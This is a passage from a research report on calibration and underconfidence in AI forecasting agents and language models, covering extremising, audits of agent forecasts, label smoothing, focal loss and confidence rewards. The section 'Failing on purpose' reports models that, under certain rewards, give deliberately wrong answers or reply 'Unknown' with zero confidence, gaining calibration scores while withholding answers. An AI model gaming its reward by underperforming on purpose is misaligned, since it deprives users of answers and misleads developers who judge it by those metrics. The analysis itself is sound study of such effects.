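The argument also requires the single forecasts to be calibrated. If they differ only because of random noise in how the model arrives at a number, they are too extreme and averaging may correct them. The forecasts of the ten agents in the AIA Forecaster probably differ both because the agents run different searches and because a model's output is partly random.

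### Are single runs underconfident too?

We can use the scores in the table to check roughly how much averaging could explain. The average Brier score of the single forecasts exceeds the Brier score of their mean by the average squared distance of the single forecasts from that mean. For the AIA Forecaster this difference is 0.0042, so the ten forecasts were typically only about 6 or 7 points from their mean, compared with 13 points in the invented example.

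Averaging forecasts this close together removes little variance. If the mean forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, which is a guess, the slope would be 1 + 0.0042/0.0625, or about 1.07. If the single runs had been calibrated, their mean would then have been only slightly underconfident, and extremising with a = 1.73 would have been far too strong. Since extremising that much helped, o3's single forecasts were probably underconfident too.

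This applies to one model on one set of questions. Outcomes over the same few weeks are also related, since one market move can settle many questions. Events that month may have been easier to predict than anyone had reason to expect, which would help explain why the superforecasters' forecasts needed extremising too.

A later test of single runs gave the opposite result. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a paper partly from the same lab, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the news and forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Extremising its single forecasts with the same √3 slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs instead improved the score to 0.1417.

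GPT-5.1's single forecasts were therefore not underconfident enough to need such a large correction, though a smaller one might have helped. The prompt included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have made the model hedge more if it had any effect.

Noise may have hidden some hedging. By the same calculation as before, GPT-5.1's single forecasts were typically about 10 points from their mean. Yuan and colleagues also asked for the probability of each event and of its opposite, which should add up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 points. A model whose forecasts vary this much from run to run could hedge on average and still give many forecasts that are too extreme, and extremising would make those errors larger.

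The two results come from different models and from questions set about two years apart, so they don't show whether newer models hedge less. A better test would be to extremise both single runs and the averages of several models' forecasts on the same questions.

### When an agent discounts its own analysis

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, studied hedging differently, by reading what an agent wrote. Its blog post *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes Claude Opus 4.6 forecasting whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million voters and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters as primaries, which gives 1.34 million, just over the threshold. It called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance that turnout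 would exceed 1.3 million, but more than 2 million people voted.

The case comes from a larger audit in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had been settled by the end of the year. The agents used a frozen collection of web pages so that they couldn't look up what happened. Opus 4.6 was the most accurate single agent, with a Brier score of 0.131. Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of its forecasts, roughly the 5% with the worst scores and the 5% whose scores were furthest behind those of a more accurate system built by FutureSearch.

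The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130. One recurring error was to make a good forecast and then fall back on a more conservative starting assumption. FutureSearch suggests that training against overconfidence could be responsible, but the audit didn't test that.

The New York forecast was poor, but the agent's calculation didn't justify a confident "yes" either. The turnout ratio needed to be at least 1.18, and the historical figure was 1.22. If the ratio typically varied by 0.2 between elections, the chance of passing 1.3 million would be about 58%. Falling from 58% to 25% also takes the forecast past 50% and makes it more extreme, rather than moving it towards the middle.

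In two other cases, the agent confidently forecast that something wouldn't happen, which is even less like hedging. It gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto, although it had identified the route by which the Council later did so. It gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact, shortly before Donald Trump called Nicolás Maduro. The agent may have trusted its own analysis too little, but its final forecasts were too extreme.

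The researchers' choice of cases also limits what those cases show about calibration. A perfectly calibrated agent that gives 8% to a hundred events should see about eight of them happen, and those eight would be among its worst scores. Statistical underconfidence means giving forecasts such as 70% for events that happen 90% of the time. Most of these forecasts score fairly well, so an audit of the worst forecasts would miss them. The comparison with the more accurate system helps identify avoidable mistakes, but it still selects for large errors.

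The audit also found overconfident forecasts. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, but it fell by 5%. The agent also took a union leader's threats at face value and gave a 72% chance of a long strike by Nigerian university staff, but no such strike took place.

The full set of 1,417 questions is better evidence about calibration. The calibration component of Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.005, so its forecasts were typically about 7 percentage points from the observed rates. Liptay and colleagues describe the leading agents' calibration curves as sagging, much as human forecasters' curves do. Where a curve sags below the diagonal, events happen less often than forecast. This makes forecasts above 50% overconfident and those below 50% underconfident, so the agents seem to have overestimated the chance of events rather than pulled their forecasts towards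 50% from both sides.

Liptay and colleagues also averaged the forecasts of four agents: two runs of Opus 4.6, one of Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of GPT-5.4. On the 1,367 questions in this comparison, the average scored 0.125, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.6 alone. All of the improvement came from better separating likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error was slightly higher, at 0.007, which fits the argument about averaging but could also reflect the worse calibration of the Gemini and GPT agents.

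### Evidence of overconfident forecasts

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models that December and found all of them overconfident. The models answered 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, without searching for news.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 |
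| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 |

The paper's ECE figures, which reach 0.395 for GPT-5.2, are probably too high. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%, so it seems to have given its confidence in "no" instead. Scoring a confident "no" as a confident "yes" would create large errors that the model didn't make. The confidence gaps in the table should be mostly unaffected, because the paper's averages appear to count a 20% chance of "yes" as 80% confidence in "no".

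Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction more closely, and its most extreme forecasts were overconfident at both ends. Events it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time, and those it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time, though the second figure comes from only 20 forecasts. Extremising these forecasts would have made them worse.

Nel suggests that human feedback may reward confident answers, while Alur and colleagues attribute hedging to the same kind of training. Neither study compared a model before and after that training. Earlier sections gave evidence that post-training usually increases confidence, which favours Nel's explanation. But that evidence comes from questions with known answers, and the effect on forecasts could be different.

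Models trained to forecast can also be overconfident. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. It had to name an outcome, such as the winner of an award, and state its confidence. Its average confidence was about 50%, but only 37% of its answers were right. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. The overconfidence was mostly in answers given with more than 50% confidence, and below that level the model was close to calibrated.

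*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also supports the idea that a model's forecasts can start out too moderate. Training on proper scoring rules reduced calibration error on 965 new questions and produced many more low probabilities. The original model may have been hedging on unlikely events, in which case its high forecasts would have been too low. Alternatively, it may have overestimated how often events happen in general, which would have made its high forecasts too high.

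A forecaster can have a high rate of bad misses and still be well calibrated. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight leading models and found that, on about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. A single forecast does worse than 50% whenever it favors the wrong outcome, and a calibrated forecaster who is always 75% confident favors the wrong outcome a quarter of the time.

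The latest results differ by developer. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents designed small experiments and forecast whether particular results would occur. Three GPT-6 models and Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. These averages don't show whether the agents pulled their forecasts towards the middle, because an agent's probabilities can be too low on average without being close to 50%.

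A forecaster can also avoid near-certainty and still be accurate. On FutureSearch's leaderboard for June to August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate single agent, with a Brier score of 0.116 on 2,015 yes-or-no questions. It made fewer forecasts with at least 98% certainty than most of the other agents. The Brier score penalises such caution only slightly. Forecasting 97% for an event with a 99% chance adds only 0.0004 to the expected penalty, while forecasting 70% for an event with an 85% chance adds 0.0225. The second forecast is in the range where extremising helped the AIA Forecaster.

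## How can a loss or reward leave a model underconfident?

Developers often blame training for underconfidence, even though they score models with log loss and the Brier score. Both are strictly proper, so a model gets its best average score only by stating the true probability. Training can still leave a model underconfident in two ways. The training target may be improper, with its best score at a confidence below the true probability. Or training may stop before the model reaches the best score, in which case the result depends on where the model started and which errors the target penalizes most.

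Improper targets are mostly a story about image classifiers from 2016 to 2021. The evidence on language models is newer and concerns rewards.

### Cures for overconfidence that lower the target

Image classifiers were at first overconfident. Guo and colleagues linked this to late training, when a network that already labels nearly every training image correctly can still lower its log loss by assigning those labels higher probabilities. Raising the probability of a correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the network's log loss on new images got worse late in training even as its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%.

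Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and increasing it kept helping well beyond the setting with the best accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose only slightly, and only at the strongest settings, so weight decay didn't clearly make the model underconfident.

Label smoothing can overshoot, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Christian Szegedy and others introduced it for image classifiers in work published in 2016. Ordinary training gives the correct label a target of 1 and every other label a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a share e of the target and spreads it evenly over all K labels, so the correct label's target becomes 1 − e + e/K and every other label's becomes e/K. If a label has probability p of being correct, its average target is

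p(1 − e + e/K) + (1 − p)(e/K) = (1 − e)p + e/K.

The model minimizes log loss by outputting this average target instead of p. With e = 0.1, a true probability of 0.98 becomes 0.932 if there are two labels and 0.882 if there are 1,000. The shortfall is e(p − 1/K), so it is largest when the model should be most confident and zero when p is 1/K, as in a random guess.

A model at this optimum has lost no information, since subtracting e/K and dividing by 1 − e recovers p. Temperature scaling recovers p only roughly, because it uses the same a for every prediction. With two labels, turning 0.932 back into 0.98 takes a = 1.49, while turning 0.68 back into 0.70 takes a = 1.12.

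Developers accepted this drawback because smoothing had other benefits. Ashish Vaswani and others used e = 0.1 in 2017 for the first transformer, a translation model, and noted that it made the model more unsure but improved its translations. A network that would otherwise overfit may also need the lower target. It ends up underconfident only if smoothing lowers its confidence more than overfitting raises it.

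Mixup, introduced in 2017, changes the images as well as the labels. It blends two training images, say 70% cat and 30% dog, and sets the targets to 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Log loss is still proper for the blended images, but users submit unblended photographs, and a network trained on few targets near 1 may be underconfident about those. If all blending proportions are equally likely, the larger share averages only 0.75. Sunil Thulasidasan and others reported in 2019 that mixup improved calibration. In 2021, Yeming Wen and others found that combining mixup with an ensemble could make calibration worse, because averaging the ensemble's predictions also lowers confidence.

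Focal loss changes the formula itself. Tsung-Yi Lin and others designed it in 2017 for detecting objects in photographs, where easy patches of background can swamp the training. If q is the probability the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ log q,

with γ usually set to 2. The first factor shrinks towards zero once the model is fairly sure, which leaves little to gain from becoming surer. Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that this loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0, and that its optimum can lie above or below the true probability. With two labels and γ = 2, the expected loss is lowest at 0.58 when the true probability is 0.70, and at 0.81 when it is 0.98. That is a much bigger cut than label smoothing makes.

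### What newer image classifiers showed

By 2021, the overconfidence these methods were meant to correct had become less common. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. Pre-training one family on up to 300 times as many images had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pre-training made models more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters most for calibration.

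Some models of that generation were clearly underconfident. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) measured the gap separately for each class in ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. The last column below gives a rough overall gap, assuming every class counts equally.

| Model | Classes underconfident | Average gap in those | Average gap in the rest | Implied overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
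| ViT | 48% | −4 | +7 | +2 |
| CaiT | 68% | −7 | +10 | −1 |
| BeiT | 82% | −9 | +9 | −6 |
| DeiT | 80% | −10 | +9 | −6 |
| SwinT | 86% | −12 | +9 | −9 |

The published training recipes for DeiT and Swin include both label smoothing and mixup, which fits this pattern. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of either method, and the models differ in other ways.

Temperature scaling brought SwinT's implied overall gap between confidence and accuracy to about zero, but 64% of its classes were still underconfident, by an average of 5 points, and the rest were still overconfident, by an average of 9. A single temperature moves confidence in the same direction for every class, so it can't correct both groups.

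Developers generally pre-train large language models to predict the next token without smoothing the target. So if training makes a current chat model underconfident, the reward used in post-training is the more likely cause.

### When training stops short

Even a proper score only determines where training would end if it ran to completion. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 and must learn a single probability whose true value is 0.9. If each training step changes its log-odds by the difference between 0.9 and its current probability, the first five steps take it to 0.60, 0.67, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78. If training stops there, the model is underconfident by 12 percentage points. A model that starts at 0.99 has only reached 0.985 after five steps, so stopping there leaves it overconfident.

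Language models are usually overconfident when confidence training begins. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026, revised October), the smallest Qwen model, before training, stated about 95% confidence on a set of mathematics problems and solved 25% of them. Ending that training too early should leave such a model overconfident.

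In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, the model became underconfident, apparently by accident. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with some of the source texts removed, its average confidence settled near 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps, even as its accuracy rose. In one reply, the model correctly named the company that produces the motoring series *The Grand Tour*, explained that the answer came directly from one of its sources, and gave a confidence of 10. They think the model had probably mistaken the 0–100 scale for a 0–10 scale.

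The RLCR reward could have reinforced that mistake. At the start, the model was right about 28% of the time but stated about 81% confidence. If every question had been equally hard, its expected reward would have been −0.20 at 81% confidence, 0.05 at 10% and 0.08 at the correct 28%. Switching from 81% to 10% would have captured nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement. If the model then wrote 10 every time, there would be no replies with a better number for training to reinforce.

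The reward can't fully explain the stuck runs, since one of them used a correctness-only reward, which ignores confidence. When Tan and colleagues repeated the runs, the problem mostly went away, and they left the stuck runs out of their main results.

### When overconfidence costs more than underconfidence

Proper scores agree on the best answer, but they can differ in what they charge for missing it. The Brier score charges the same for an error in either direction. The "Brier-log hybrid", which Sean Wu and others proposed in 2026, does not. It pays c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

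pc + (1 − p)(c + ln(1 − c)) = c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c).

This is highest at c = p, as it should be. At p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives 0.339, stating 0.9 gives 0.209 and stating 0.5 gives 0.292. Overstating by 0.2 therefore lowers it by 0.13, compared with only about 0.05 for understating by the same amount.

This imbalance has a rationale. Suppose that each user gains 1 from a right answer, that users' thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each user loses enough from a wrong answer that acting breaks even at their threshold. If each user acts only when the model's confidence exceeds their threshold, their average payoff is exactly the hybrid reward. A user with a threshold of 0.99 loses 99 from a wrong answer, so a few such users account for much of the penalty for overconfidence. Putting all users' stakes on one scale, as in the earlier section on what calibration is worth,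 gives half the RLCR reward instead. The choice between the two rewards depends on how much weight the users with the highest stakes should get.

Tan and colleagues arranged a series of proper rewards from one end to the other. Their two adjustable families, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, fill the space on either side of RLCR, and a larger k means a position further from the middle. The penalties at p = 0.7 follow from their formulas:

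| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR (Brier) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

If a model could state exactly the confidence it aimed for, it would aim for 0.7 under every reward except the first, under which all numbers are equally good. If its stated confidence is instead equally likely to land 0.2 above or 0.2 below its aim, it should still aim for 0.7 under the Brier penalty. Under the hybrid, the best aim is 0.6, so the model states 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability and is underconfident by 10 points on average.

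The effect shrinks quickly as the slips get smaller. With slips of 0.05, the best aim under the hybrid is 0.69. Slips that small may be closer to what trained models produce. Tan and colleagues reproduce one set of eight replies from a run with a different reward. The model gave essentially the same answer in all eight, with a confidence of 70 in seven and 60 in the other.

The effect requires errors in the number the model states, and doubt about p isn't enough to produce it. If a model thinks its chance of being right is either 0.5 or 0.9, and both are equally likely, the best number to state under the hybrid is still 0.7, because the expected reward depends only on the average of p. Tan and colleagues describe the incentive more loosely, as applying when a model is unsure of its chance of being right.

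### How the trained models came out

Tan and colleagues used these rewards to train three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and from two versions of HotpotQA, the original and one with sources removed. They report accuracy minus confidence, but this report uses confidence minus accuracy, so the signs below are reversed. All figures are in percentage points.

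| Reward | Qwen2.5, BigMath | Qwen2.5, DeepMath | Qwen2.5, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5, sources removed | Qwen3, sources removed | Gemma 4, sources removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +32 | +57 | +33 | +55 | +38 | +59 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | +18 | +8 | +33 | +23 | +33 | +39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | +4 | +1 | +13 | +1 | +21 | +9 |
| RLCR (Brier) | +2 | −1 | +12 | +6 | +15 | −6 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | +11 | +6 | +16 | +2 |
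| Brier-log hybrid | +1 | −3 | +11 | +5 | +18 | +2 |

The table leaves out Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where more than half of the replies were malformed under some of the rewards.

Tan and colleagues conclude that rewards towards the underconfident end tend to produce less confident models than the other rewards do, but those models are not necessarily underconfident. The hybrid left Qwen2.5 nearly calibrated on BigMath and still 11 points overconfident on HotpotQA. Only five of the 36 results in the table are underconfident, none by more than 6 points.

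The size of the penalties may explain the big differences at the top of the table better than their direction does. For an error of 0.2 either way, Overconfidence-1000's penalty is about a tenth of RLCR's. Such a weak penalty puts little pressure on a very overconfident model to change, even though it penalizes understating confidence slightly more than overstating it.

Comparing RLCR with the hybrid is a better test of direction, since both penalties are substantial. Switching from RLCR to the hybrid lowered the gap by less than 2 points in each of four columns out of six, but raised it by about 3 points for Qwen3 and 8 for Gemma 4. The largest underconfidence in the table came from RLCR, whose penalties are symmetrical. With one reported run for each combination, differences of this size could easily be chance. Unequal penalties are a sound reason to expect some underconfidence from an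 imprecise model, but these experiments don't show that they cause much of it.

Question difficulty mattered far more. Tan and colleagues divided BigMath into thirds according to how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved each problem. Qwen2.5 solved about 95% of the easy problems, 75% of the medium ones and 32% of the hard ones under every reward shown here.

| Reward | Gap, easy | Gap, medium | Gap, hard | AUROC, all problems |
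|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +4 | +24 | +66 | 0.53 |
| Overconfidence-1 | −16 | −4 | +24 | 0.77 |
| RLCR (Brier) | −9 | −3 | +19 | 0.82 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −12 | −11 | +11 | 0.83 |
| Brier-log hybrid | −10 | −5 | +17 | 0.85 |

Overconfidence-1's penalties slightly favour overconfidence, yet it left the model more underconfident on easy problems than the hybrid did. This may be because the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, as its lower AUROC shows. That strengthens the hard-easy effect, which seems to have outweighed the penalties' slight push towards overconfidence.

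The hybrid also lowered accuracy on one dataset, DeepMath, where Qwen2.5 solved 26% of the problems with it, compared with 41% under RLCR and 42% under the correctness-only reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties favor low-confidence replies early in training. Those replies are right less often, which leaves fewer right answers to learn from. The hybrid also gives the model even less incentive than RLCR to improve on hard problems. If a model has a 20% chance of success and reports that as its confidence, its expected reward is 0.02 under the hybrid and 0.04 under RLCR.

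Grading errors can lower the target confidence for language models, much as label smoothing does for image classifiers. Tan and colleagues mention such errors as a possible source of bias. If a grader rejects a tenth of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones, an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns credit only 85.5% of the time, so a proper reward trains the model to state 85.5%. The HotpotQA experiments accepted an answer if its words overlapped enough with the reference, so a right answer in different words could fail. Testing the model with the same grader would hide the problem, because the model's stated confidence would match the faulty grades.

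### Failing on purpose

Some rewards instead make a model sound unsure by scoring wrong answers higher. Damani and colleagues' experiment showed that the Brier penalty alone has this effect. The same happened when Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 this way on BigMath. Its accuracy fell to 0.01%, and its ECE was 0.005.

Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. With the penalty doubled, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

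p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5. An attempt with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.08, so a model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and report zero confidence, which earns 0. If the weight on the Brier penalty is k, the expected reward for honest effort is p − kp(1 − p), and its slope at p = 0 is 1 − k. Any weight above 1 therefore lowers the reward when the model improves slightly on the hardest questions. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest that avoids this.

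Qwen2.5's results on HotpotQA with sources removed match the arithmetic. Easy questions included both texts needed to answer them, medium questions included one, and hard questions included neither.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
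| Correctness minus log loss | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The model trained with the doubled penalty gave about a sixth fewer right answers on easy questions than the one trained with the correctness-only reward, and less than half as many on hard ones. Replies from the last step of training show that it lost right answers by declining to answer. For one question, two of its eight replies were "Hog", with confidence 60 and 70, and the other six were "Unknown" or something similar, with confidence 0. For another, all eight replies were "Unknown" or similar, with confidence 0.

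The model trained with the doubled penalty gives up, but it scores better than the RLCR model on most of the usual measures. On the same questions, it had a lower ECE (0.04 against 0.06), a better Brier score (0.12 against 0.20) and a higher AUROC (0.89 against 0.75). Its overall accuracy was 29%, against 42% for RLCR, so a developer who selected models on calibration alone would pick the less accurate one.

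Models don't always give up under such rewards. The doubled penalty barely harmed Qwen2.5 on BigMath, though it reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath. When Tan and colleagues lightened the penalty by cutting the weight on log loss to about 0.19, and kept stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1, Qwen2.5's accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness on every dataset.

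A model that replies "Unknown" with zero confidence is calibrated, because those replies are always wrong. An underconfident model is right more often than its stated confidence implies. Both sound unsure to a user, but rescaling can correct an underconfident model's confidence, while it can't recover answers that a model has withheld. Comparing a model's accuracy with that of the same model trained only for correctness helps to tell the two problems apart, since understating confidence doesn't by itself make any answer wrong.

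## Does confidence learned in training still fit in deployment?

A model can finish training perfectly calibrated and still be underconfident once people use it. Its confidence reflects how often it was right on the training questions, and the questions people ask may be easier.

### When the questions get easier

Suppose a model got 35% of its training questions right and learned to give calibrated confidence on them. Out of 1,000 training answers, 350 were right and 650 were wrong. Say the model gave 50% confidence to 130 of the 1,000 answers, and 65 of those were right and 65 were wrong. Whatever led the model to give 50% confidence was therefore present in 18.6% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

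In deployment, the model is right 85% of the time. If the same evidence still appears in 18.6% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 answers, the model assigns 50% confidence to 158 right answers and 15 wrong ones. It is right on 91% of these 173 answers.

The same calculation works at every confidence level. Moving from 35% accuracy in training to 85% in deployment multiplies the odds of being right by (0.85/0.15)/(0.35/0.65), or about 10.5. If the model instead trains at 85% accuracy and people use it on questions where it is right 35% of the time, the shift divides the odds by 10.5 and the model is overconfident.

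| Stated confidence | Actually right: trained at 35%, used at 85% | Actually right: trained at 85%, used at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 2% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 80% | 98% | 28% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 64% |

The right correction for this kind of underconfidence adds about 2.35 to every log-odds value. Extremising can't correct it, because it leaves 50% unchanged and lowers 20%, which should rise to 72%.

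The average error depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Let D be its average confidence on right answers minus its average on wrong ones. Under the same assumption, average confidence in use is

training accuracy + D × (accuracy in use − training accuracy).

With D = 0.4, the model would average 55% confidence while being right 85% of the time. Its confidence regresses toward its training accuracy, and this kind of regression to the mean may also explain the hard-easy effect.

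The assumption is that right answers look the same to the model in training and in use, and that wrong answers do too. It fails if the model can distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Suppose 20% of the training questions are additions, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and the rest are multiplications, which it gets right 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy in training is 35%. If it states 95% confidence on additions and 20% on multiplications, it stays calibrated whatever share of users' questions are additions. Real models probably fall somewhere between this case and one where the assumption holds.

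An early experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), reported in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, came close to testing this. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, using its success rate on each type of problem as the target. The median success rate was 21%. They then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, where the median was 65%. The model was underconfident on these questions, which they attribute to its higher accuracy.

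Its confidence did adjust, though. Always stating the best single number from training would have left a confidence gap of 31 points. The trained model's gap was at most 16 points, which was its average error across confidence bins. A second version, which learned to predict whether each answer was true or false, had an average error of 38 points, worse than always stating the single number. The test changed the type of mathematics as well as the difficulty, so difficulty may not explain all of the error.

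### Why training questions are often hard

Reinforcement learning gives developers a reason to remove easy questions. In the usual method, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is right and only correctness counts, no answer scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

The cutoffs vary a lot. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), rewards on a set of mathematics problems barely rose until the developers kept only problems that a starting model solved in one to four of eight tries. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes keeping problems with success rates above zero and up to 80%, or up to 40% for instruction following. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) used a looser rule, dropping questions that a weak model solved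 at least 15 times out of 16.

Some developers put a few easy questions back. *MiMo* (2025) found that removing every problem the model always solved made training unstable, so it drew from a pool of those problems 10% of the time. Many filters also remove questions the model never solves. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, drops problems with success rates of 0% or 100% after each pass through the data. Filtering therefore narrows the range of difficulty and can raise or lower average accuracy on the remaining questions.

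A filter affects confidence only if the model learns its confidence on the filtered questions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on filtered questions in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They first removed questions that the model always solved. During training with three confidence rewards, RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, they also discarded any group of eight answers that were all right or all wrong.

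Discarding those groups distorts the success rates that remain. A question the model solves 95% of the time produces a mixed group only 34% of the time, and in those groups the model is right 85% of the time. A mixed group of eight has at most seven right answers, so the observed success rate cannot exceed 87.5%. A proper confidence reward would push the model's confidence towards these lower rates on easy questions. On hard questions the distortion raises the observed rate, so 5% becomes 15%.

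Wang, Luo and colleagues report expected calibration error (ECE) and the part of it that comes from overconfident bins. Subtracting that part from the total ECE gives the underconfident part. The models answered correctly about 65% of the time on the mathematics sets and 44% on the others.

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Underconfident part | Other subjects: ECE | Underconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
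| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.048 | 0.312 | 0.002 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.241 | 0.015 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.021 | 0.324 | 0.004 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.182 | 0.034 |

With the three rewards alone, nearly all the underconfidence was in mathematics, where the models were more accurate. That fits the difficulty explanation, but the last row suggests that the filter wasn't the main cause. That row adds CalibSFT, a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that teaches the model a wide range of confidence values, based on its success rate over 50 tries and on whether the particular answer was right. The filter during reinforcement learning was the same, yet the underconfident part in mathematics fell from 0.048 to 0.013.

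Wang, Luo and colleagues blame the narrow range of confidence values a model states before reinforcement learning begins. Fewer than 5% of Qwen3-8B's values were below 0.5, and training can't reinforce values that the model rarely states. After RLCR alone, the model's average confidence was only 10 points lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39 points lower.

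Test questions can be selected for difficulty too. OpenAI built SimpleQA, the set of questions about obscure facts on which RLCR models were overconfident. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that the question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A model calibrated on ordinary trivia may look overconfident on questions selected this way. If a developer lowered the model's confidence to fit SimpleQA, it could become underconfident on ordinary trivia. The questions were also hard for Anthropic's models, so their difficulty isn't specific to the models used to select them.

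### What carries over to new subjects

How badly confidence fits new questions depends on what the model learned to base it on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, where accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

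Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, confidence read from inside the network had a correlation of 0.73. This confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it tracked output consistency, which is how concentrated the model's probability is on a few options, whether or not they are right.

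After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic, its confidence on new arithmetic questions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. After medical training, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The confidence of arithmetic-trained models also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on medicine or academic subjects. The arithmetic test questions were multiplications that closely resembled the training problems, while the new medical topics included ophthalmology and skin diseases.

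Consistency is defined as

1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / log(number of options),

so it is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 60% to one of four options and splits the rest equally. Its consistency is 0.20 whether the favored option is right or wrong. Its accuracy is 60% in the first case and 13% in the second. A confidence based only on consistency must be the same in both, so if it falls between the two, it is too low for the first question and too high for the second.

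In the medical results, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was slightly too low on questions it answered with middling accuracy and far too high on many that it consistently got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly at random, although its accuracy often did.

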